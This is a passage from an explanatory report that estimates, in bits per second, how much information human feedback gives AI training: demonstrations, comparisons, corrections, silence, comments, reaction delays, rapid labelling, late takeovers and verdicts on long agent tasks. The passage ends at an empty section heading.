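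Morris and colleagues attribute the result to verdicts carrying less information but also less noise. The verdicts on k attempts at a problem provide at most k × H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a verdict at pass rate p. For four attempts at the initial pass rate of 76%, that is about 3.2 bits. The text of the attempts contains far more information, but it is noise without the verdicts. Features that help solve the problem appear more often in successful attempts, while irrelevant features appear equally often in successful and failed ones, so the effects of the irrelevant features cancel as attempts accumulate. A demonstration has no labels to separate the useful steps from the author's phrasing, so the model has to learn them together, and a very small update can't hold both.

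*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar argument about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but they are about the next word and only incidentally relevant to the task. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same reasoning to recommend small updates for reinforcement learning, since each attempt yields only about 1 bit.

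The 15-point gain probably overstates what training 13 numbers can do. In a second set of results, with a different training set-up, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raises that to 91.8%. Some of the larger gain may come from learning to present answers in the form that the checking program accepts. Still, training 13 numbers raised the average score on six maths tests, most of them harder, from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

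The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports this view with evidence that programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions.

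Demonstrations can still be the better choice when storage is not scarce. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026), training on 1,200 demonstrations brought a model's score on the hard part of a benchmark to 0.785. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from verdicts raised the untrained model's score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning after the demonstrations added 0.22 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar problems. The remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt. When every attempt at a problem fails, the method cannot separate better attempts from worse ones, because the verdicts carry no information (H(0) = 0).

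All of these verdicts come from programs that check answers. A human verdict also holds at most 1 bit, and the argument about cancelling noise applies to any judgement of the model's own attempts. A rater's random errors also average out if more verdicts are collected, but a bias, such as a preference for long answers, does not. At a minute each, 90,000 human verdicts would take 1,500 hours.

### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

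People cannot always demonstrate what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Many people also find a robot arm hard to control. A learner that treats demonstrations as exactly what people want would copy the aggressive driving and the clumsy movements.

Their remedy is to treat demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about the same thing. As in the slider experiments, the learner has to find the weights w that a person gives to known features, such as speed. By Bayes' rule,

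P(w given all feedback) ∝ P(w) × P(demonstrations given w) × P(answers given w)

The second factor requires a model of how people demonstrate. The usual one assumes that they are more likely to show behaviour with a higher reward R:

P(demonstration given w) ∝ e^(β × R(demonstration))

The number β sets how much the learner relies on the demonstrator, and at β = 0 the learner ignores demonstrations. Suppose the learner starts with even odds that a driver wants speed or caution. The driver's demonstration is three times as likely if they want speed, but their answer to a comparison is six times as likely if they want caution. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of caution, so a clear answer can outweigh a sloppy demonstration.

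Bıyık and colleagues also prove a theorem about the order. If the learner chooses its questions by information gain, collecting demonstrations first provides at least as much information as collecting them last. The total splits into two parts:

I(w; demonstrations and answers) = I(w; demonstrations) + I(w; answers given the demonstrations)

The first part is the same no matter when the demonstrations arrive. The second part can benefit only if the learner sees the demonstrations before choosing its questions, because it can then skip questions the demonstrations have already answered.

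The theorem assumes that people demonstrate according to the formula above, and that the timing does not affect what they show. The second assumption is doubtful, because Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, cite evidence that people give more useful demonstrations when they can see which kinds would help, and a robot's questions might help them see this. The proof also seems to have a gap. It is sound for a single question, but for several questions it depends on the best choice at each step producing the best series, which the theorem's paper concedes it cannot guarantee.

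In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first gave consistently but only slightly better results. Having a demonstration at all mattered more than when it came. One demonstration and ten questions matched 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. Since a question yields at most 1 bit, the demonstration can hardly have carried more than 20 to 35 bits about the reward, however many numbers it took to record the movement. Adding more demonstrations helped less reliably. With the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, learning was slower with three than with one.

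### Pushes and edits

A correction starts from what the system has already done, so the rater only has to supply the difference. If a robot carries a cup well but tilts it near the end, a person can push the arm upright for a second and leave the rest of the movement alone. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) record each correction as a pair, the robot's path and the person's changed version of it. Their learner also makes slightly distorted copies of the person's version and trains a reward model to score that version above the copies.

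Where the person pushes suggests which part of the movement was wrong, and the direction of the push suggests what would be better. The learner can use this information only if it can represent what the person cares about. Mehta and Losey programmed a real robot arm to consider the distance to the goal but not the angle of the cup, then had simulated people correct it. A standard method treated every push as information about the goal. Their own method, which learns without a fixed list of features, did better. When they programmed the robot with all the relevant features, their method did no better than the standard one and sometimes did worse.

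Edits to text work similarly. Suppose an answer has eight sentences, at most one of them false, and the learner considers all nine possibilities equally likely. The rater either strikes out one sentence or leaves the answer alone, and this choice among nine options conveys up to 3.2 bits. If the rater is right 80% of the time and errors are spread evenly over the other options, the formula for brain-computer interfaces gives 1.85 bits. Reading the answer and striking the sentence might take half a minute, so the rate is 0.06 bits per second, ten times the rate for comparisons. Real errors are often harder to find than this. But once a rater has found one, marking it takes a second or two and records where the error is, which a thumbs-down would not.

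A person who can step in at any moment can focus on the mistakes the system is currently making. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes a robot that learned from a teacher in real time how to handle objects, with less than an hour of real-world training.

### What the moment of a correction reveals

Most methods use only what the person changes, but the timing of a correction also suggests that the robot's behaviour was acceptable at first and then got worse. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) turns both kinds of evidence into comparisons, using 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects.

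To learn from how people correct the robot, the method compares the corrected path with the robot's planned path at 30 matching points and assumes that the person preferred the correction at each one. To learn from when they correct it, the method uses the robot's movement before the person stepped in. The simplest version assumes that the person liked each moment of that movement less than the one before. Another assumes that their opinion rose to a peak and then fell. A neural network learns a value for each moment that fits these assumed preferences.

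Nobody can observe how much the people valued each moment, so Wang used two indirect tests. The first was to infer where on the table the person wanted the object to go. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the mismatch between the inferred and true positions was 0.07 using how people made their corrections and 0.16 using only the timing. The second test was to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. Timing did better on this test, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18.

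The positions also allow a rough estimate of the information in a correction. The table had about 2,500 possible positions, and the test required the learner to place the goal to within about 3 centimetres. If the goals were spread evenly, locating one that precisely would take about 4 bits, more than a single press of a good-or-bad button could convey.

These results call for some caution because the networks learned from examples with known goals. A method built on the run-up to a correction would also be expected to predict the next correction well. A combined method performed strongly on both tests but did not clearly beat the better single method on either. The results held for people whose corrections the networks had not seen. The experiment did not use the learned values to control a robot, so it remains unknown whether robots would behave better after learning this way.

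### What silence may mean

When people correct a robot's mistakes, the absence of a correction is also evidence. Suppose that one action in ten is bad and the rater steps in at 90% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. When the rater does not step in, the chance that the action was bad falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the rater is watching only half the time, it falls only to 5.8%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how closely the rater is paying attention, which the learner usually has to guess.

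Cederborg and colleagues studied silence in feedback from 26 people who watched videos of Pac-Man. The participants could press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and on average they stayed silent 30% of the time. The learner treated each key press as right with probability 0.7, which gives 0.12 bits per press by the formula for a noisy binary answer. After one press for "correct", the learner assigned a 70% probability to the action being good, and after two, it assigned 84%.

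After two videos with no instructions about silence, half the participants learned that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. They then saw the same videos in mirror image, so that they judged the same actions without noticing. The researchers measured the quality of the feedback by the average score of a learner over its first 1,000 games:

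| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People, silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People outperformed the simulated teacher because it marked every departure from a single way of winning as bad, whereas people accepted other good moves. Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful, perhaps because it interfered with how they naturally teach.

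The learner also did best when it treated silence as approval, even for people who had heard that silence meant criticism. This may reflect what people naturally mean by silence. But the play in the videos was much better than random, and marking every action "good" worked better than marking every action "bad". In videos of poor play, treating silence as approval might make the learner perform worse.

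Silence can also mean that a person is busy. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017) describes an experiment in which 13 people steered a simulated robot's arm by flexing one forearm, while using the other hand to reward or punish the robot. They gave less feedback whenever the arm had to move and they had to concentrate on steering. They also tended to give less feedback in total than when giving feedback was their only task, though the difference was not statistically significant. A learner that treated every pause as approval would have counted the arm's movements as approved just when nobody was judging them.

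### Written comments

Comments let people say why they like or dislike something. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 104 pairs of people played a game as learner and teacher. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around and collect coloured shapes, but only the teacher could see what each shape was worth. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could write whatever they liked, and the teachers wrote 1,040 messages in total.

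In 63% of the rounds, the teacher judged what the learner had done, as in "good job". In 34%, the teacher described what was valuable, such as by saying that yellow was bad. Only 6% contained an instruction about what the learner should have done, such as going to the top left. Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first and moved to simple praise as the learner improved, which is sensible if the learner already knows the rule and only needs confirmation.

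To infer the values, Sumers and colleagues first measured how positive or negative a message was and then worked out what it was about. "Good job" refers to the objects the learner has just collected, and a remark about yellow refers to every yellow object. The program then estimated the values of the colours and shapes that best explained the tone of all the messages. A version that made extra assumptions about what people leave unsaid performed almost as well as human learners, even though the humans also saw their scores.

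The information in the game's feedback can be measured in bits. Colour determined whether an object was good or bad, and shape determined by how much. There were 36 possible assignments, so the teacher had at most log₂(36), or 5.2 bits, to convey. One example reads "pink is good, but go for the squares next time". A learner that knew how the game worked could use this to identify one colour out of three and one shape out of three, which is 3.2 bits. Typing those ten words at 40 words per minute takes 15 seconds, a rate of 0.2 bits per second. Saying that the top left would have been better conveys 2 bits by picking out one corner of four, but the objects are in different places in the next round.

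Comments are less efficient when the learner does not know what they refer to. The game had only a few colours and shapes to talk about. But if a rater calls a chatbot's answer "a bit much", the remark could be about its length, tone or claims, and the learner has to work out which.

### Comparing feedback by human time

Hardly any experiments give people equal time with each kind of feedback, but one by Mehta and Losey came close. Fifteen people taught a robot arm by physically guiding it, with five people on each of three tasks, and each person tried four learning methods. Every method allowed six interactions. People gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings in the researchers' own method, and six demonstrations in a method based on plain imitation. The whole process took roughly 10 minutes with either method.

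The mixture led to significantly better behaviour than the six demonstrations on only one task, in which the robot had to keep its distance from the person. It beat the other two methods on all three tasks. Those two methods took more than 15 minutes, but the extra time was spent on computation, so it is a poor measure of human effort. The methods also differed in how they learned, as well as in the feedback they received. In tests with simulated people, Mehta and Losey used their own learning method throughout and varied only the feedback. All three kinds together led to better results than any one or two.

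Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people train a robot arm to reach a goal around an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They chose these numbers because the two methods had come equally close to the true reward in simulation. People preferred the robot trained with both demonstrations and comparisons. The robot trained only with demonstrations sometimes did not try to reach the goal, because its learned reward gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. But people did not find the combined method easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for the computer to prepare each comparison, which adds up to more than 11 minutes.

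The wait for each question largely determines which kind of feedback saves time. In the simulations, one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 questions. With a 45-second wait for each, those questions would take a person 7 to 19 minutes, so even a slow demonstration would be worthwhile. If there were no wait and each question took 5 seconds to answer, they would take about 1 to 2 minutes in total, and a person who struggled with the controls might do better to skip the demonstration.

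People can also add a judgement to the demonstrations they give. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) proposes that they report how far a demonstration has advanced the task. When demonstrations were noisy, these reports were more consistent than ordinary numerical ratings, and they required no extra time or effort. They could help a learner tell the useful parts of a clumsy demonstration from the detours, which it cannot do from the movement alone.

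## Delay between behaviour and judgement

In an experiment by Bıyık and colleagues, people teaching a robot lost time waiting for its questions, but each answer referred to a specific question. Other delays take none of the rater's time but still lose information, because the learner can no longer match the feedback to the behaviour the rater meant.

*Lag* is the time between a person's action and its visible effect, as when a cursor trails behind the mouse. *Reaction delay* is the time between an event and the rater's response to it. *Deferred evaluation* is a judgement that a rater gives only after a long task has ended or its results are known.

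### When a delay costs nothing

Suppose a rater spends an hour comparing recorded clips, and every answer reaches the learner exactly one day later. The learner can match each answer to its pair of clips by counting back a day, so the rater provides as many bits per second as they would without the delay. This is because the delay is fixed and known, and no judgement depends on an earlier one.

If each question depends on the previous answer, the delay recurs with every exchange. For an answer that carries I bits and takes t seconds to give, a delay of d seconds makes the rate

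rate = I / (t + d)

An answer that carries 0.5 bits and takes 5 seconds gives 0.1 bits per second with no delay, and 0.01 with a delay of 45 seconds. A rater can do something else during a long delay, so it mostly adds clock time rather than working time. A delay of a fifth of a second is too short to use for anything else, so many such delays can add up to a lot of lost working time.

An uncertain delay causes a different kind of loss, because the learner can't tell which behaviour the rater judged. Suppose a robot makes several movements a second and the rater presses a button marked "bad". If the press could refer to any of the last eight movements, the learner would need another log₂(8) = 3 bits to identify the one the rater disliked.

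### Lag between hand and screen

People steer a cursor by watching it, so each part of a pointing movement depends on seeing the result of the part before. *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (MacKenzie and Ware, 1993) measured what happens when the cursor lags behind the mouse. Eight people who were used to a mouse moved a cursor to a vertical strip and clicked. The strips were 6 to 48 pixels wide and 96 to 384 pixels away. The software produced four lags by delaying the mouse readings. The shortest, 8.3 milliseconds, was as close to zero as the equipment allowed.

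| Lag (milliseconds) | Movement time (milliseconds) | Errors | Throughput (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 911 | 3.6% | 4.3 |
| 25 | 934 | 3.6% | 4.1 |
| 75 | 1,059 | 4.9% | 3.5 |
| 225 | 1,493 | 11.3% | 2.3 |

The longest lag slowed the average movement by 582 milliseconds, more than two and a half times its own length. MacKenzie and Ware's explanation uses the same idea as Crossman and Goodeve's derivation of Fitts's law, that a harder movement takes more corrections. The person pays for the lag in every correction, so the lag should multiply the difficulty of the movement. The equation that they fitted to their data is

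MT = 230 + (169 + lag) × ID

with both times in milliseconds. For a 4-bit movement, it gives

no lag: 230 + 169 × 4 = 906 milliseconds, or 4.4 bits per second

225 milliseconds of lag: 230 + 394 × 4 = 1,806 milliseconds, or 2.2 bits per second

The lag adds 900 milliseconds, which is 225 for each bit. It would add only 450 to a 2-bit movement.

The equation accounts for 93.5% of the variation in movement times. A rival equation, in which lag adds the same time to every movement, accounts for 89.8%. The difference is modest, but in the raw data lag also slowed the harder movements more. The lag changed every 14 movements, and only the first two of those were for practice, so the slowdown may be somewhat smaller for people who have time to adapt.

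MacKenzie and Ware urge caution about lags beyond the 225 milliseconds they tested. As an illustration, they predict that a 7-bit movement with half a second of lag would take 5.9 seconds, although their equation gives about 5. Without lag, the same movement would take 1.4 seconds.

Ware and Balakrishnan (1994) went on to test lags of 70 to 812 milliseconds. Twelve people used a tracking device to reach for a small virtual object in three dimensions. Lag multiplied difficulty again, and at a higher price:

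MT = 739 + 1.59 × (266 + lag) × ID

Each millisecond of lag added 1.59 milliseconds per bit of difficulty, compared with about 1 for the mouse. This experiment is better evidence about long lags than about difficulty, because it used only two distances and one size of object, which gave difficulties of about 2.3 and 3.2 bits by MacKenzie's formula.

Shorter lags also matter. In the mouse experiment, 25 milliseconds of lag made little difference, but 75 reduced throughput by almost a fifth. Ware and Balakrishnan recommend input devices with less than 50 milliseconds of lag, and point out that the display adds its own. They estimate that a screen showing 10 new images a second adds about 175 milliseconds, enough to make selecting a small object 1.2 seconds slower. Even a screen showing 30 images a second adds about 50 milliseconds, so some published throughput figures probably underestimate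 what people can do. Fitts's metal plates had no lag, but this explains little of the gap between his 10 bits per second and the mouse's 4 or 5, because MacKenzie and Ware's equation gives only 4.4 bits per second for a 4-bit movement without lag.

For a rater who clicks once after reading for a minute, a lag of 225 milliseconds adds less than a second, or about 1.5%, to the total time. The same lag matters far more to someone who demonstrates a task by steering a robot over a video link, because the whole demonstration consists of movements guided by sight. With very long lags, people can make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then move again. MacKenzie and Ware expect this to prevent errors but take even longer.

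### Which action did the rater mean?

People who watch a system act in real time respond a fraction of a second late, by which time it may be doing something else. The best-known way of handling this delay is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), from Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict the feedback each possible action would get, then takes the action with the best prediction.

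Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games. In Tetris, the agent took less than one action per second, so it was clear which action a key press referred to. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out of a valley. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so several actions went by before anyone could respond.

TAMER therefore divides each key press among the recent actions. It starts from a curve f, which gives the probability of each length of reaction delay. The share that an action receives is

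credit = ∫ f(x) dx

where x runs from the time since the action ended to the time since it began. The credits for all recent actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds within 0.2 seconds, and for Mountain Car they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Suppose a person presses a key just as an action ends. That action began only 150 milliseconds earlier, so it gets no credit. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The learner compares the key press with its prediction for this weighted mixture and corrects the prediction accordingly.

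The credits describe the learner's uncertainty about which action the person meant, but don't remove it. Shares of 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% leave an entropy of 1.56 bits. This uncertainty is harmless if the agent does the same thing for half a second, because all the candidates are then the same action. But when the agent changes its action constantly, the learner needs many key presses to distinguish the right action from those just before and after it.

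In Mountain Car, 19 people used TAMER to train agents that at first did better than agents learning from the game's own score. One of the score-trained agents caught up after about five attempts at the hill. In Tetris, where it was clear which move each judgement referred to, agents trained by nine people cleared an average of 66 lines by their third game. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

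Later methods have kept the idea of a delay curve, changed its shape, or dropped it:

| Method | Assumption about delay |
|---|---|
| TAMER, in Mountain Car | Any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, equally likely |
| Deep TAMER | Any delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds, equally likely |
| COACH | A fixed number of steps, with fading credit for earlier ones |
| GUIDE | One constant delay for everybody |

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to extend the method to agents that see only the pixels on a screen. With 15 minutes of feedback, people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling, often better than the trainers could. The window is 9.5 times as long as the one for Mountain Car, which allows for slow responses but adds log₂(9.5), or 3.2 bits, of uncertainty about when the event happened. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still uses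 the older approach, a curve that rises quickly and then tails off, and applies it to spoken feedback.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced the COACH algorithm in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They put the usual human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The wheeled robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a reward could refer to any of about 18 decisions. COACH counts back a fixed number of steps from the reward and credits the decisions up to that point, giving less credit to earlier ones. The trainer can choose how far back a reward reaches.

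*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced key presses with continuous feedback. People moved a mouse up and down a scale to show how well an agent was doing, and the program shifted the whole signal back by one constant delay. This loses nothing if people do lag by a constant amount. In tests with fifty people, 10 minutes of feedback raised success rates by up to 30% over an agent that learned without people. But GUIDE also adds the game's own score to the feedback, so this result does not show that a constant delay is more accurate than a spread of delays.

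Delays differ between people, and people seem to be poor judges of their own. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, had 22 people judge a robot arm that was trying to put a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. All of them responded with some delay. When they adjusted a simulated teacher to behave as they had, seven set its delay to a hundredth of a second or less. The delays people chose did not correlate significantly with their measured delays. In a separate simulation, longer delays slowed a learner that used TAMER. Developers who want to correct for a rater's delay should therefore measure it, for example by including a few events where the right response is obvious.

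Delay can also change what a judgement means. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog whose moves the researchers had scripted. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the same step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, and −18.3 if it had already been doing equally well. People were rewarding improvement, so a learner that stores this praise and reuses it after the dog has improved will reinforce a step the trainer would now punish.

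### Labelling ten images a second

A program that accounts for how people's reaction delays vary can let them work much faster than they could by responding to each item separately. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed online workers a stream of images for 100 milliseconds each and asked them to press the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. By the time a worker pressed the key, about four images had gone by. The instructions told workers they would miss some, to keep them from worrying about it.

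Krishna and colleagues first measured how late people respond by having 1,000 workers react to dots of a particular colour. The average delay was 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92. The program treats each key press as a bell curve of probability, centred on the images that appeared about 378 milliseconds earlier.

A constant delay of 378 milliseconds would have cost nothing, because the program could simply have looked that far back. The variation is what loses information. By the constant used for effective width in pointing tasks, a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds is as much uncertainty as an even spread over 4.133 × 92, or 380 milliseconds, which is nearly four images. Suppose that one image in 100 shows a dog. A key press that identified it exactly would provide log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. If the press could refer to any of four images with equal probability, it provides

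log₂(100/4) = 4.6 bits

so the blur costs 2 bits. It costs less if some of the four are more likely than others, or if an image classifier has already ruled some of them out.

Other workers can supply the missing bits because each sees the images in a different random order. The first worker's key press could be a response to the dog or to any of three other images. The second worker sees the dog among different neighbours, so each of those three images has only about a 3% chance of being a candidate again. Two key presses would usually be enough to identify the dog if nobody made mistakes. Krishna and colleagues used five workers because people miss some images at this speed.

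They compared the results with those of three workers who labelled each image at their own pace. *Precision* is the share of images labelled as dogs that really show dogs, and *recall* is the share of all the dogs that the workers found. On average over three kinds of image, careful labelling took 3 × 1.7 seconds, or 5.1 seconds of work per image, and rapid labelling took 5 × 0.1, or 0.5 seconds. Precision was 97% for both methods, but recall fell from 96% to 81%. The method also worked for text:

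| What workers looked for | Seconds per item, careful / rapid | Precision, careful / rapid | Recall, careful / rapid | Saving in total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1.5 / 0.1 | 99% / 99% | 99% / 94% | 9 times |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 1.7 / 0.1 | 97% / 98% | 99% / 83% | 10 times |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 / 0.1 | 93% / 90% | 89% / 74% | 11 times |
| Positive tweets | 4.25 / 0.25 | 93% / 94% | 97% / 84% | 10 times |
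| Synonyms of a word | 6.23 / 0.6 | 89% / 88% | 94% / 86% | 6 times |
| Articles on a topic | 14.33 / 2 | 96% / 95% | 94% / 81% | 11 times |

The times are for one worker. Three workers labelled each item carefully and five labelled it rapidly, but the articles needed only two.

Rapid labelling is ten times faster than careful labelling, but it provides only about eight times as much information per second of human work because its recall is lower. One image in 20 was a real example, so the correct label had an entropy of 0.29 bits. With the average precision and recall for images, careful labelling provides 0.26 bits per image, or 0.05 bits per second, and rapid labelling provides 0.20 bits per image, or 0.40 bits per second. The rapid rate is also higher than the 0.14 to 0.24 bits per second estimated for comparisons of short robot clips.

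Missing a fifth of the dogs hardly matters when building a dataset from a practically unlimited supply of images, but it would be a serious flaw in safety checks, where the aim is to find every dangerous output. With ten workers per image, recall rose to 96%, and the method was still about five times as fast as careful labelling.

The method works best when the thing people look for is rare. At 100 milliseconds per image, workers began to miss many more examples of it once they made up over 35% of the stream. To keep recall above 70%, the stream should contain no more than one example every 400 milliseconds. The method works badly for noticing that something is absent. When workers had to press the key for images without a dog, they caught only 31%, and the stream had to slow to 500 milliseconds per image before recall reached 90%.

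Workers judging images at speed were most likely to miss the unusual ones. Of the images they missed, 72% were untypical of their category, so a dataset of dogs would contain plenty of Labradors and too few rare breeds. A reward model trained on such judgements would probably be least reliable on unusual cases, and adding more workers might not help if they all miss the same ones.

The articles averaged 105 words, and workers had 2 seconds for each. That is six to nine times the reading speed that Zheng and Meister give, so the workers must have been skimming. Someone skimming an article can tell whether it is about housing, but would not notice a false claim in the third paragraph.

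### Taking over too late

A person who supervises a self-driving car can take the wheel when it makes a mistake, and the car can learn from what the person does next. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies what happens when the person takes over late. Suppose a robot veers off its path and the supervisor steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment, but it may not learn to stay on the path. In the paper's simulations, learning from late takeovers was less effective overall than learning from prompt ones.

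Besides reacting slowly, a supervisor may take over late because they are distracted or are waiting to see whether the system recovers by itself. Small errors may also become visible only once they have added up. Zhu and colleagues saw such delays arise naturally when people supervised simulated cars, and sometimes the person took control too late to prevent a crash. They expect the problem to grow as systems improve, because people will trust better systems to recover from small mistakes.

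A longer delay also makes it harder to identify the mistake. The learner needs 2 bits to find one bad step among the last four, and 4.9 bits to find one among the last 30. Treating all 30 as bad would punish many harmless steps.

To deal with the delay, Zhu and colleagues use the supervisor's tolerance as evidence. If a tolerant supervisor stepped in during one stretch of driving and a strict supervisor let another stretch pass, the first stretch was almost certainly worse. Their method uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn from such comparisons how bad each action is. It also makes distorted copies of the supervisor's own actions and learns to rate the larger distortions as worse. The car then learns to avoid bad actions, even in situations where nobody took over. In simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid robot, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

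The method requires supervisors to report roughly how tolerant they were. Zhu and colleagues assume that people know this in hindsight, but participants in Huang and colleagues' study could not estimate their own delays. Both may be true, because it is probably easier to remember letting a car drift for several seconds than to notice a reaction delay of a third of a second.

### One verdict after hours of work

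AI agents now work for so long that the rater often judges only the result. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour. These times are for people, and an agent may be much faster.

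At a success rate of one half, a perfect verdict of "success" or "failure" carries 1 bit. Suppose an agent works for three hours, and a rater then spends 30 minutes checking the result and is right 90% of the time. The verdict carries 0.53 bits, which gives

per second of attention: 0.53 / 1,800 = 0.0003 bits

per second of clock time: 0.53 / 12,600 = 0.00004 bits

The first rate is about a twentieth of the 0.006 bits per second estimated for comparing chatbot answers. The second is a seventh of the first, but this further loss can be avoided. If seven agents work on separate tasks and finish half an hour apart, the rater always has something to check, and the two rates become equal. The extra agents would not help if each task had to wait for the verdict on the previous one.

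Running agents in parallel does not increase the information a verdict gives about any one task. If an agent took 1,000 steps and a single early mistake ruined the result, locating the mistake takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, and the verdict supplies at most one bit. A rater could find the mistake by checking whether the work was still sound at step 500, then at step 250 or 750, and continuing to halve the range. Ten correct checks would be enough if the mistake remains visible afterwards.

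Judging the work in stages can also provide more information from the start. Suppose, as a simplification, that a 27-hour task consists of 27 one-hour parts that succeed or fail independently. For the whole task to succeed half the time, each part must succeed 97.5% of the time. A verdict on one part carries 0.17 bits, so 27 verdicts carry 4.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single verdict at the end. If checking the parts takes no longer than checking the whole, the rater provides 4.6 times as much information in the same time. In practice, checking the parts may take longer because the rater has to understand unfinished work.

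Waiting can make judgements more accurate. A rater might judge correctly whether a new piece of software is any good 75% of the time after reading it, and 95% of the time after using it for a month. The first judgement carries 0.19 bits and the second 0.71, so if both take the same amount of attention, the later one provides nearly four times as much information per second of attention. Knox and Stone took the opposite approach in TAMER, where the trainer is supposed to foresee an action's long-term effects and judge it at once. The learner then doesn't have to work out which of many past actions led to a result, but the method depends on the trainer's foresight. They left tasks with delayed results to future work.

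Results also depend on luck. Suppose that half of an agent's decisions are sound, that sound decisions turn out well 80% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 40% of the time. A rater who knows only how a decision turned out has 0.12 bits of information about whether it was sound. That is less than the 0.19 bits from judging the software hastily, so a rater who waits for the results should still examine how the agent reached its decision.

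Long waits also make feedback less useful while AI systems are changing quickly. METR estimates that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A verdict that depends on four months of results would probably be about a model that its developers had already replaced. They could still use it to teach the new model what people want, but it might contain little information about the new model's mistakes.

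## Evaluation without sight

A rater can do something else while waiting for an agent to finish a task, but not while listening to a song by an AI system, because listening is part of the work. The sense a rater uses can therefore affect the rate of feedback, both when the rater takes in the output and when they respond. After hearing the song, the rater may use the same sense to respond or a different one, such as sight to follow a cursor to a button. A blind rater could judge the same song equally well and find a key by touch.

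### Why sound takes longer than pictures

A viewer can see a whole picture at once and decide how long to look at it. A recording has a fixed length, and a listener can't make sense of two recordings played together, so hearing both takes as long as their lengths combined.

Suppose that a comparison carries 0.36 bits, the estimate for chatbot answers, whether the rater is comparing sounds or pictures. After two 30-second clips, the rater needs perhaps 3 seconds to decide and click. For pictures, *HPSv3* (2025), which describes a reward model for AI-generated images, gives two examples of pairs that people judged in 5.7 and 9.6 seconds on average. Taking the midpoint of about 7.6 seconds,

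two 30-second clips: 0.36 / 63 = 0.006 bits per second

two images: 0.36 / 7.6 = 0.047 bits per second

The images give about eight times as much information per second, only because they take less time. Miller's limits on how finely people can judge were broadly similar across several senses, so time may matter more than which sense is used.

People can take much longer to judge pictures when the task is harder than spotting a dog in a rapid stream of images. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a handful of raters took an average of 7.5 seconds to compare two representational paintings and 13.9 seconds to compare two abstract ones. The 15 experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had to compare paintings on several qualities and look for at least 10 seconds, and their median times were 21 to 28 seconds per pair. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based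 Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), comparing two sets of eight generated images took 106 seconds on average, or almost 7 seconds per image.

Evaluation by sight can be slow when the output is a video. For *CREMD* (2026), a dataset on dog emotions, people labelled clips that averaged 15.8 seconds, and their median response times were 13 to 15 seconds. An output that plays at its own pace slows raters down, whether they watch it or listen to it.

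### Reading and hearing the same answers

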